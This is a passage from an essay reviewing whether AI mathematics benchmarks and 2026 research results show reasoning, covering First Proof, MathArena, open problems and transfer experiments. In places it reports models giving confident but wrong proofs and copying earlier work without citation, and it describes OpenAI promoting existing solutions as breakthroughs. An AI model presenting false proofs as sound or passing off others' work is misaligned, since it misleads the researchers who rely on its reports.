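The easy laws are the more informative part of the test. Most of their proofs apply the law only three times, and a simple program that searches from both ends finds all 63 in under five seconds. The models usually failed by including steps the law does not justify, so the low scores suggest unreliable symbol manipulation more than a lack of creativity. If the test had asked only for labels, a model could have scored 100% on this set by always answering that the law forces collapse. All three models date from April 2025, so these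 scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

The zeros on the open laws are harder to interpret. Each law has a definite answer, but no one had found it when the models tried, and since every model scored zero, the scores cannot rank them. Xie and colleagues argue that success would be evidence of creativity because no known general procedure solves the task. That argument became weaker a month later, when *Trace-Tree Magmas* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) described a program that builds infinite magmas automatically.

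The elements of these magmas are trees. By default, a ◇ b is the pair ⟨a, b⟩, so a product records its inputs. The program then adds exceptions derived from the law. If the law has the form x = s ◇ t, the exceptions make that last multiplication return x instead of a new pair. The program still has to prove that no two exceptions give different results for the same inputs, and that the law holds for all trees.

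The program produced certificates that Lean accepted for 600 laws from the ALPS collection, about one in seven of those left after the initial screening. Xie and colleagues' longer prover runs had found infinite magmas for only four laws in that group, so nearly all of the 600 were new. The program also found the first known infinite magmas for 28 laws that the Equational Theories Project had left open. Many ALPS laws remain unsolved, but a model that solved one of the 600 would be doing something a fixed search procedure can now do. As with Stage 2, a correct certificate would not show whether the model had invented the magma or followed a known recipe.

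### A challenge that bars ordinary code

Restricting what a system may use is another way to learn how it finds its answers. In *Modular Arithmetic Challenge*, Tao (2026) announced a competition in June that imposes such restrictions, with François Charton, a co-author of the 2019 paper on the integration network, and five others. Entrants submit a neural network that multiplies two whole numbers and gives the remainder after division by a prime. For example, 7 × 8 = 56, which leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 11. The primes can have up to about a thousand digits.

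Ordinary code can do this in one line, but the rules forbid using such code for the main computation and limit the network's size and running time. Networks can already do the task very accurately with small numbers, and the organisers want to know how far this extends. A high score would show that a network of limited size can carry out the calculation itself, which a Stage 2 score cannot show about a language model. It would not necessarily show that the network learned the calculation, because the rules let entrants set its weights without training, for example by working them out by hand.

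## Do test scores predict success in research mathematics?

Most of the tests described so far use problems that a person or a program has already solved. Their scores indicate research ability only if the tests have predictive validity. In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) notes that success on them did not have to carry over to open questions. AI has since solved enough open problems that it is possible to check whether the success carried over.

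### Contest scores and harder tests

MathArena, a platform run by researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, began by testing models on new competitions, whose problems were too recent to be in the training data. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the best model's average across MathArena's tests rose from 45% in May 2025 to 84% a year later. The researchers do not run every model on every test, so these averages include statistical estimates of the missing scores.

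Some individual scores rose faster. On the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which requires full proofs, the best model released before the contest scored just under 5%. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 contest. It also scored 97% on two high-school contests that require only final answers. The researchers no longer consider those two contests useful for distinguishing the leading models. In August 2025 they had collected 12 contest problems that no model they tried could solve. By spring 2026 the best score on those problems was 80%.

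The researchers therefore added tests based on recent research papers. In one, the model must find a number, formula or other specific object that a paper establishes. In another, the model receives an altered, false version of a published result with a request to prove it. The model passes if it answers that the statement is false or that it cannot prove it.

| Model | Final-answer contests | USAMO 2026 | Research questions | False statements |
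|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 74.1% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | 66.4% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 67.0% | 37.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | 59.8% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 66.1% | 44.6% | 45.0% | 9.2% |

These seven models rank in almost the same order on contests as on research questions. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.93. The agreement is probably stronger because both tests require final answers. The correlation between rankings on contests and on false statements is 0.75, and Claude Opus 4.6 drops from fourth place to last. A mathematician who wants help with a conjecture needs a model that can detect when the conjecture is false, and contest scores are a poorer guide to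 that ability.

### Unpublished problems from working mathematicians

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, comes closer to research by using problems that arose in its contributors' own work and whose proofs they had not published. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released ten such problems in the paper *First Proof* and kept the answers encrypted for a week while anyone could work on them.

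The February results were mixed, and there is no official score because the organisers did not grade the entries. In the organisers' own trials, models produced a confident proof for every problem, but only two were correct, as Howlett (2026) reported in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. A nearly identical proof of one of those two already existed. An archived website contained a sketch of the proof for another problem, but the models still could not fill in the gaps. OpenAI ran an internal model with feedback from human experts and believed that six of its ten solutions were probably correct, but mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of them. Because human experts were involved, nobody could tell how much of the work the model had done.

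*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter round in June. The organisers asked mathematicians for problems that needed a non-standard idea and had a proof of at most eight pages. Contributors could not discuss their problems with AI except through a service that kept no record of the text. The organisers then tested several models on the candidate problems for up to 30 minutes each, and none solved any of the ten problems in the final set. They dropped two other candidates because the answers followed quickly from published work.

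The organisers ran the four competing systems themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human help. Thirty specialists graded the solutions, at least two per solution, without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The best system, ProofCouncil, is a harness, meaning a program that calls several AI models and has them check one another's work. It solved six or seven of the ten problems, depending on how borderline grades are counted, according to Howlett (2026) in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five by itself.

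The quality of the work varied widely. One system solved a problem on random differential equations in a new way that impressed the referees, but no system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. Three systems solved another problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published earlier. Several solutions copied phrasing from the earlier paper without citing it, which the organisers say they would have treated as plagiarism from a human.

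A third round in October used problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages and penalized wrong solutions. First Proof (2026) reports that the two leading entrants each solved two more problems than in June.

| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the systems | Entrants | Organisers | Organisers |
| ProofCouncil | did not take part | 7 of 10, for $3,200 | 9 of 10, for $1,888 |
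| OpenAI's public model | no official score | 5 of 10, for $117 | 7 of 10, for $36 |

The other October entrants did worse. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that MerLean, an academic harness, scored 4; Siege, which Anthropic built on Claude Opus 5.5, scored 3; and a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 0. Siege submitted nothing for five of the problems. Together, all the October entrants solved all ten.

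Ten problems allow only rough comparisons. A system that solves 7 of 10 could have a true success rate from about 35% to 93%, so chance or an easier set could explain a gain of two problems. The gap between 9 and 0 is too large to be explained by chance. The scores also cannot be used to estimate the share of research problems that AI can solve, because the June organisers removed candidate problems that were too easy for existing models. *AI and humanity's long conversation*, an October 2026 essay written before the third round's results came out, calls First Proof probably the most comprehensive picture available to research mathematicians, but too young to extrapolate from.

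### Open problems solved in 2026

The first major results came while First Proof was still testing models on problems with known solutions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists the main ones:

- In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerned how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart.
- In July AI produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra.
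- In August OpenAI released results on ten open problems from its model Astra, which was not yet public, with a Lean proof for each.
- In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering hundreds of problems. One proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.
- In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models. Lean's community certified the proof the next day.

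djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had fallen. Of the top 100, mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

In general, AI succeeded on set problems before it succeeded in research. But nearly every measure of AI rose over the same period, so the order is weak evidence for the value of any particular test. A useful test would separate the models that go on to do new mathematics from those that do not. There is little evidence on whether any test does this, because many of the most famous results came from internal models that outsiders could not test.

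Astra is a partial exception because its test score and research record agree, although the test came after the research. It produced ten research results in August and solved seven First Proof problems in October. A forecast of Anthropic's research based on Siege's First Proof score would have been far too low. Siege solved three problems, and the next month Alpöge and internal Claude models proved the most famous conjecture in mathematics. The two results are not directly comparable, because Siege used a public model without human help.

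A low score on another test was misleading in the same way. In the spring, the best model scored 17% on a MathArena test that requires Lean proofs of recent research results. By October, OpenAI had complete Lean proofs for about 42% of the problems in its release. The OpenAI model was newer, and it probably had more computing power, since MathArena's researchers tested what models could do on a reasonable budget. Test scores depend on the model and the computing power available, and both can change within months.

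### Why the number of attempts matters

An open problem is useful as a test because nobody has published a solution, so the model cannot have memorised one from its training data. Contamination is still possible, for example because a problem may only appear to be open. Quanta Magazine reports that Thomas Bloom, who keeps an online list of Erdős's problems, changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that some of these had been solved years earlier. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts that OpenAI faced a backlash in October 2025 after its researchers promoted mathematical breakthroughs by GPT-5. The model had found existing solutions to problems that Bloom's list still marked as open.

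Unpublished work can also reach an AI company if a mathematician discusses it with a chatbot. This worry arose in a September dispute over credit for OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the question is whether researchers can safely use the companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. First Proof's ban on discussing its problems with ordinary chatbots guards against the same risk.

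Even with no contamination, a list of successes does not give a success rate. A system that solves 1% of 4,000 problems produces 40 results, while one that solves half of 20 produces ten. When OpenAI announced its August results, an expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* objected that the company had given a cost of around $2,000 but no account of failed attempts.

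OpenAI went further in its October release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company said it was publishing statistics on the number of problems attempted, and that the average result had taken about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The model had tried approximately 4,000 research problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 problems with results, or about 9% of those attempted. OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of the problems attempted. The model solved special cases in another 27% of the 372.

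Including failed attempts raises the average computing time per result from three hours of ChatGPT Pro to about 32, assuming each failure took as long as a success and the model tried each problem once. Some results required far more than the average. OpenAI told reporters that the Navier–Stokes proof used about 10,000 AI agents and cost millions of dollars.

A success rate also depends on which problems are in the set. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) took one conjecture from each of 200 randomly chosen recent mathematics papers, rather than using famous problems. They gave each conjecture to GPT-5.6 Sol. If that model failed, they tried GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and then GPT-6 Astra Pro, which was also given the earlier attempts. The median cost of a pass was between $0.41 and $1.71.

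The models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples, covering about 62% of the conjectures. New instances of the same models checked these solutions and approved 84% of them, which lowers the share of conjectures resolved to about 52%. No human expert checked the solutions, so that figure is provisional. The models classified about 60% of the approved counterexamples from the first two passes as standard examples that a specialist would try early. Some relied on careless wording in the conjecture. For one conjecture in number theory, the model offered the trivial group, which has a single element and which the author had probably meant to exclude.

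The rate of about 52% is not directly comparable to OpenAI's 6%, because they don't measure the same ability. Only a few people may have read a conjecture from a recent paper, while specialists have tried for decades to solve a famous problem without success. The kinds of solution also differ, with counterexamples making up 56% of the proposals in the random sample but only 21% of OpenAI's October results, perhaps because people have already tried the obvious counterexamples to well-known conjectures.

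djbinder's count avoids one kind of selection, since how often papers mention a problem does not depend on whether a company wants to advertise the solution. It still gives no number of attempts. Tao, in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), writes the general claim about AI's ability as a template with several blanks. Some AI tools can do some research tasks in some fields, at some expense, with some human supervision, at some success rate and some level of quality. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis settles which task, but anyone planning to use AI for research also needs the expense, the supervision and the success rate.

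### The Fields medallists' declaration

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration against the companies' use of mathematical problems as a benchmark. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, published it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The declaration accepts that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but objects that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding.

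They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, because people had not managed to solve it with the ideas they already had. Other mathematicians then studied the proof, simplified it and taught it, until a graduate student could learn the ideas from a textbook. An AI company can now announce a solution without isolating the new methods or crediting earlier work. If mathematicians never study the proof, the field gains a true statement but little understanding. Solving a problem would then no longer be a good proxy for insight.

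First Proof's results support part of this. In October, referees found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for exposition, even though nine of the ten were correct. Abouzaid and colleagues also say that finding good conjectures and definitions is at least as important as proving theorems, and that they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can do it.

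The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a partial reply in October in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). He was answering a harsher statement by another group, the Association for Human Mathematics, which had complained that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson compared this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had requested all those strange identities. He argued that once people understand the new proofs, they will be able to use the ideas elsewhere. He agrees with the medallists that human understanding should stay central, and differs mainly in expecting AI's proofs to add to it.

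There are early signs that mathematicians can absorb this work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique in two "deeply creative" solutions to very different problems from OpenAI's October release. Leech and colleagues report that researchers have already built on the weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI has promised to improve citations and exposition in future releases and to fund workshops on understanding the results. It is unknown how much mathematicians will absorb, since the process the medallists describe normally takes years.

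### Whether new proofs require reasoning

The medallists' complaint is about the value of solving problems, and someone can accept all of it and still believe that the models reason. Finding a correct proof may take a great deal of reasoning even if nobody bothers to read it, and a proof found by mechanical search could give mathematicians an important new idea.

New proofs are much stronger evidence of reasoning than a score on set problems, because a model cannot recall a proof that nobody has written, and a lucky guess will not pass Lean. Search could still explain the proofs, as it could for the programs that solved nearly all of the magma problems. But those programs could handle only one kind of problem, while OpenAI said that the unit distance result came from a general-purpose model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at that problem.

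The models also don't simply reproduce the way people write proofs. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared the earlier results that proofs cite and found that AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as they were to human proofs. A system could show this difference in style whether or not it reasons.

The answer still depends partly on how reasoning is defined. Nwadike and colleagues judge it by how the system searched, which a finished proof does not record. OpenAI released summaries of the model's work for only ten of its October results. If reasoning requires only the ability to derive new conclusions by valid steps, the models that produced these proofs plainly reason about mathematics. Separate evidence is needed to determine whether they can do the same in other subjects.

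### Old forecasts and the equation tests

Several cautious forecasts have failed. In a 2022 online discussion of *OpenAI Solves (Some) Formal Math Olympiad Problems*, one participant gave AI a less than 8% chance of winning Olympiad gold by the end of 2025, and AI reached that standard in July 2025. Howlett's report on First Proof in February 2026 opened with the verdict that AI was not about to replace mathematicians. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, had expected public models to solve two or three of the ten problems, which was about right at the time, but by October a system built from public models had solved nine.

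Litt also suggested, in the title of an interview with Epoch AI, that AI's mathematical abilities could stay "jagged", or very uneven, for a long time. This suggestion has held up better, since in October the best First Proof system was still much stronger at proving than at explaining. The results so far also don't settle whether AI can invent important concepts or theories. The open problems on these lists come with a statement to prove or refute, so they test that ability only when a solution needs a new concept.

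Ernest Davis objected that one equation verification dataset covered too little and gave away its answers. His objections are not among the failed forecasts, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not fix that dataset. The success of later models also does not show that the 2018 network's 97% measured an early form of the same ability. These later models were never developed against equation verification. OpenAI evaluates its models on open research problems during development, and MathArena names several other developers that report its results.

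The equation tests produced one ranking that can be compared with later results. In *Tree Stack Memory Units*, tree networks clearly beat a transformer on deep equations, but the language models that now prove theorems are transformers. The ranking therefore did not predict which design would lead to new mathematics. However, the experiment compared small networks trained only on equations, so it did not test the effect of training far larger transformers on vast amounts of text, which accounts for much of their later success.

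To check directly whether equation verification scores predict success on new problems, researchers could test many current models without access to code and compare their scores with their success on such problems. I have found no study that does this.

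## Does mathematical skill indicate reasoning in general?

A model that can prove new theorems may still reason badly about a contract, a diagnosis or a travel plan. Researchers can look for a link between mathematical skill and reasoning in other subjects by studying correlation, transfer and dissociation.

Correlation means that models with high mathematics scores also tend to score well elsewhere. It helps predict one score from another but doesn't explain why they go together. In a transfer experiment, researchers train a model on mathematics, test it on something else, and compare it with its own earlier version. Size and age therefore cannot explain a gain, but the model may have learned to state answers in the form the test requires rather than to reason better. A dissociation is a case in which a model is strong in mathematics and weak in another subject. One clear case refutes the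 claim that mathematical skill guarantees the other skill. But the other subject might be harder, so showing that the two abilities are separate also requires a model that is weak in mathematics and strong in the other subject.

### How a shared cause makes unrelated tests agree

Suppose four models take a mathematics test and a geography test. Size contributes 20 points to the smallest model's score on each test, and each tenfold increase in parameters (adjustable weights) adds another 20. Each model also has strengths and weaknesses unrelated to size.

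| Parameters | Mathematics | Geography |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 + 5 = 25 | 20 − 2 = 18 |
| 10 billion | 40 − 5 = 35 | 40 + 6 = 46 |
| 100 billion | 60 − 5 = 55 | 60 − 6 = 54 |
| 1,000 billion | 80 + 5 = 85 | 80 + 2 = 82 |

The correlation of 0.96 between the two sets of scores is weaker evidence of a general ability than it looks, because it comes entirely from differences in model size. Subtracting the points due to size leaves +5, −5, −5 and +5 in mathematics and −2, +6, −6 and +2 in geography, and the correlation between these remainders is exactly 0. A model that is unusually good at mathematics for its size is no more likely to be good at geography than other models of its size.

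Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, looked for this effect in the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes spotting sarcasm, evaluating logical formulas and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score that each model's size predicted, so size accounted for about a quarter of the correlation.

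Psychologists usually analyse such data with a factor model,

x = Lf + e,

where x is the list of one model's scores, f is a shorter list of underlying abilities, L states how strongly each task depends on each ability, and e is error peculiar to each task. When Kearns fitted this to the raw scores, a single factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks shared, and size accounted for nearly half of the variation in that factor. Kearns therefore proposed a "structured capabilities model", in which each ability depends on the number of parameters n:

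f = w log n + ε.

Here w is how fast the ability grows with size, and ε is the part of the ability that size does not explain. The new model also replaces straight lines with S-shaped curves, because multiple-choice scores start at the rate for guessing and cannot exceed 100%. Its three largest factors explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, so no single factor explains most of it.

Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size, but a version with the S-shaped curves and no size term gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The curves, rather than the size term, seem to have broken up the dominant factor. The new model predicted scores on held-out tasks with a smaller average error than an earlier method (1.156 against 1.473), but the difference is not statistically significant and about 70% of it comes from one task.

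The 19 tasks include no mathematics benchmark. Kearns mentions two, MATH and FrontierMath, only as examples of tests whose results should agree more closely with each other than with the results of geography or history tests.

### Correlations that include mathematics

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. Two test mathematics, GSM8K with school word problems and MATH with competition problems, and the others test general knowledge, coding and graduate-level science. A single weighted sum of the five scores accounted for 90% of the variation among the models. But the models range from Llama 2, released in July 2023, to later reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, and general progress over that time raised every score.

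The two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH, also fell at opposite ends of the next-largest pattern in the data, which accounted for about 7% of the variation. GSM8K was grouped with coding, and MATH with graduate-level science. If both tests drew on one distinctly mathematical ability, they should have fallen at the same end. This is only weak evidence because the data covered so few models.

Krakauer also reports that the general factor weakened once reasoning models arrived. It explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among the four models released since September 2024. With only four models, some pattern must explain at least a third of the variation whatever the scores are, and Krakauer accepts that the data cannot confirm the change.

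A larger and more recent sample supports the opposite view. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used a July 2026 leaderboard with 96 configurations of frontier models that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. The main factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance, and release date accounted for about half of the differences between models on that factor. Removing the effect of release date lowered the factor's share by 14.9 points, to about 60%. The four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use did not form a separate group. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions, so the study doesn't isolate mathematics.

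If larger and newer models reason better, controlling for size or date removes some of the ability that researchers hoped to find. Zhu points out this problem for dates. Newer models have better data and training, so the part of a score that rises with date includes real progress. The correlations make it reasonable to expect that a model with a high mathematics score will do well on most other tests, but they don't show whether reasoning, knowledge or scale is responsible. Similarly, Desai and colleagues found that reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with one another.

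### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 public reasoning models and found that many had improved at mathematics without improving elsewhere. Training method was a better predictor than model size or design of whether gains in mathematics carried over to other tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

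Those public models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They used each method to train the same 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. A larger model generated the worked solutions, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers.

| Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
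|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 60.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

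Both methods worked for mathematics and science. Supervised fine-tuning lowered scores in coding, medicine and following instructions, while reinforcement learning raised all of them, though some only slightly.

Huan and colleagues summarise such results in a Transferability Index. For each group of tests they average the relative gains, ΔR, and then compute

TI = 100 × ΔR(other tests) / ΔR(mathematics tests).

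The model trained by reinforcement learning scored 79.6 for other reasoning tasks, but this index probably overstates how much of the benefit carried over, because nearly all of it comes from the planning test. The model's planning score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, a relative gain of 511%, while its relative gains in science, coding and medicine were between 7% and 37%. Without the planning test, the index would be about 15. A third version of the model, which learned from shorter solutions, reached 69.3% in planning although its AIME score rose only from 13.0% to 16.0%. The jump in planning therefore had little to do with better mathematics and may mostly reflect learning to answer in the expected form. The gains of 15 points in science and 11 in coding are more believable evidence of transfer.

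Reinforcement learning may do less harm because it changes the model less. Huan and colleagues measured how far each method shifted the model's probabilities for its next words. On instruction-following prompts, the shift was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after fine-tuning on the shorter solutions, where 0 means no change.

### Whether mathematics is special as training

If mathematics taught a general skill of reasoning, training on it should help other subjects more than training on them helps mathematics. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Domains Interact* by using reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on one subject at a time. One subject was logic, with problems about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

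| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Every kind of training raised the mathematics score, and training on puzzles about liars and truth-tellers raised it almost as much as training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics helped with the other tasks much less than training on those tasks helped with mathematics, and it raised the science score less than any other kind of training did.

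Yang and colleagues suggest that the model's original training text already contained a great deal of mathematics, so almost any practice brought the skill out. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports the same pattern in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Performance in mathematics, coding and science, all common in training text, improved readily with practice in other fields. If this explanation is right, mathematics scores are among the easiest to raise, and a rise in them is weak evidence that a model is improving in subjects that are less common in its training text.

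Some of the gains in the table may not reflect better reasoning. The model began with about 41% on the mathematics test and 11% on the science test, GPQA, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, started from the same model and measured 71.6% and 43.4% on versions of the same two tests. This suggests that the untrained model in the earlier experiment was probably often failing to give a usable answer. Mathematics training raised its science score to 19.6%, still below guessing. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, mathematics training left the science score unchanged at 43.4%. There is no good evidence that mathematics training made this small model better at science.

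Yin and colleagues compared two ways of training the model on 5,000 prompts. One used mathematics problems and a program that checked the final answer. The other used ordinary chat requests and a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model was never given a correct answer. For the open-ended requests in the last row, another language model judged each reply against one from an older GPT-4.

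| Test | Before training | Mathematics, checked answers | Chat, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| GPQA (science) | 43.4% | 43.4% | 49.0% |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% |

Mathematics training and chat training each raised the coding score by 24 points, and chat training also matched mathematics training on MATH500. Reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to about 20% under both kinds of training, so better formatting does not explain these gains. Both seem to have improved something general, and mathematics training was not needed to improve it.

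Other experiments found less transfer, or none. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), 100 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics raised mathematics scores by 1.74 points and lowered scores in other fields by 0.31, and the gap widened with further training. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that scores in general logical reasoning and coding stayed level or rose slightly, and calls this effective transfer, although a level score shows only that the training did no damage. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%. When they trained on mathematics first, the final science score was 40.8%.

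Most of these controlled experiments used Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable and train on many subjects together, so the effects may differ in size for them.

### Strong in mathematics, weak elsewhere

In the transfer experiments, the model of Huan and colleagues scored 85.0% on MATH500 after supervised fine-tuning, but its score on HaluEval, a test of recognising false statements made by language models, fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. The model may have lost basic judgement, or it may still have been able to recognise false statements but obscured its answers with unwanted reasoning. It had picked up a habit of adding such reasoning elsewhere. When asked to write a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets, it produced many words typical of long mathematical workings, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". Either problem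 would serve users badly, but only a lost ability would count as a dissociation between kinds of reasoning.

Yang and colleagues' figures come closer to showing separate abilities, because they include the reverse case. Each model did better than the other in the subject it was trained on. The model trained on mathematics scored 66.3% in mathematics and 30.3% in logic, while the one trained on logic scored 60.6% and 97.7%. The logic-trained model was nearly perfect on puzzles about liars and truth-tellers but solved only 6.2% of the other puzzles, so it had probably learned a method for one type of problem. For these models, a good mathematics score doesn't imply skill at such logic puzzles, although a mathematician would normally do well at them.

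There is an equally clear gap between performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Two of the models trained by Yin and colleagues differed by 0.6 points on MATH500 and by 15 on Arena-Hard. On AlpacaEval 2, another test of open-ended requests, the chat-trained model won 61.2% of comparisons and the mathematics-trained one 29.9%. The difference on Arena-Hard remained after an adjustment for length and style, so longer or better-formatted replies did not account for it. The two models' mathematics scores would not help someone choose between them for general use.

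### Following rules in invented languages

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, looked for rule-following outside mathematics to test the claim that language models only reproduce superficial patterns, such as which words tend to appear together. Their tasks describe the rules of an invented language without giving examples, and the correct answers go against the patterns of ordinary text. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and Qwen, and collected 50 answers per task from each. They tested Qwen both with and without written reasoning before its answer.

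One set of tasks used pairs of letters that are rare in English. The control prompt listed the pairs but asked for a story in ordinary English. The other prompt described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If the models merely echoed the prompt, both versions should have produced similar text. For GPT-4o, the rare pairs made up a median of 0.2% of the letter pairs in the control stories and 57% in the stories in the invented language.

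The translation tasks were harder, with about 15 rules to apply together. The ending -qw, for example, marks the past tense in one language and the future in the other, so copying it gives the wrong meaning. Every model's translations scored higher than random strings did. A second version had about 17 rules and replaced letters with digits and punctuation, so the prompt and the correct answer shared no characters. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen with written reasoning had a median of 0.65, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo and Llama had 0.

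These results count against the view that models only copy surface patterns, and they show some abstract rule-following in non-mathematical tasks. Zimmerman and colleagues decline to call this behaviour reasoning. They also deliberately left out mathematics and counting, so their results cannot show a dissociation between mathematical skill and skill at these tasks. Comparing the two would require giving the same models matched problems in both areas, such as a set of tense rules and an algebraic system with the same number of steps.

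### Davis and Lampinen on what mathematical success implies

The integration network had learned from 80 million computer-generated examples, all of them correct. Davis argued in the 2019 critique that nobody can generate that many flawless examples in an open-world domain, where no fixed set of rules covers everything that might matter. Davis therefore held that the network's success was "in no way evidence" that deep learning would suffice for high-level reasoning in real situations.

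The argument is hard to fault for that network, which could only turn one formula into another. Davis compared the network to a calculus student who understands no concepts but has looked at 80 million examples. The argument needs more support for current language models, which learn from ordinary text before they practise on checkable problems. It also depends on training data being difficult to make, which is true of today's methods but could change.

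In *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, Andrew Lampinen (2026) draws a different lesson from later successes and defends connectionism, the view that thought arises from networks that learn patterns. Its critics, including Fodor and Pylyshyn, held that higher thought requires exact manipulation of symbols. Lampinen answers that people find this difficult too. In one of Lampinen's experiments, people who had worked through examples of a simple algebraic structure did little better than chance on formal questions about it. Mathematicians also publish flawed proofs. On this account, people and networks both use learned intuition to find the path to a proof, and both use equations, programs and proof checkers as outside tools.

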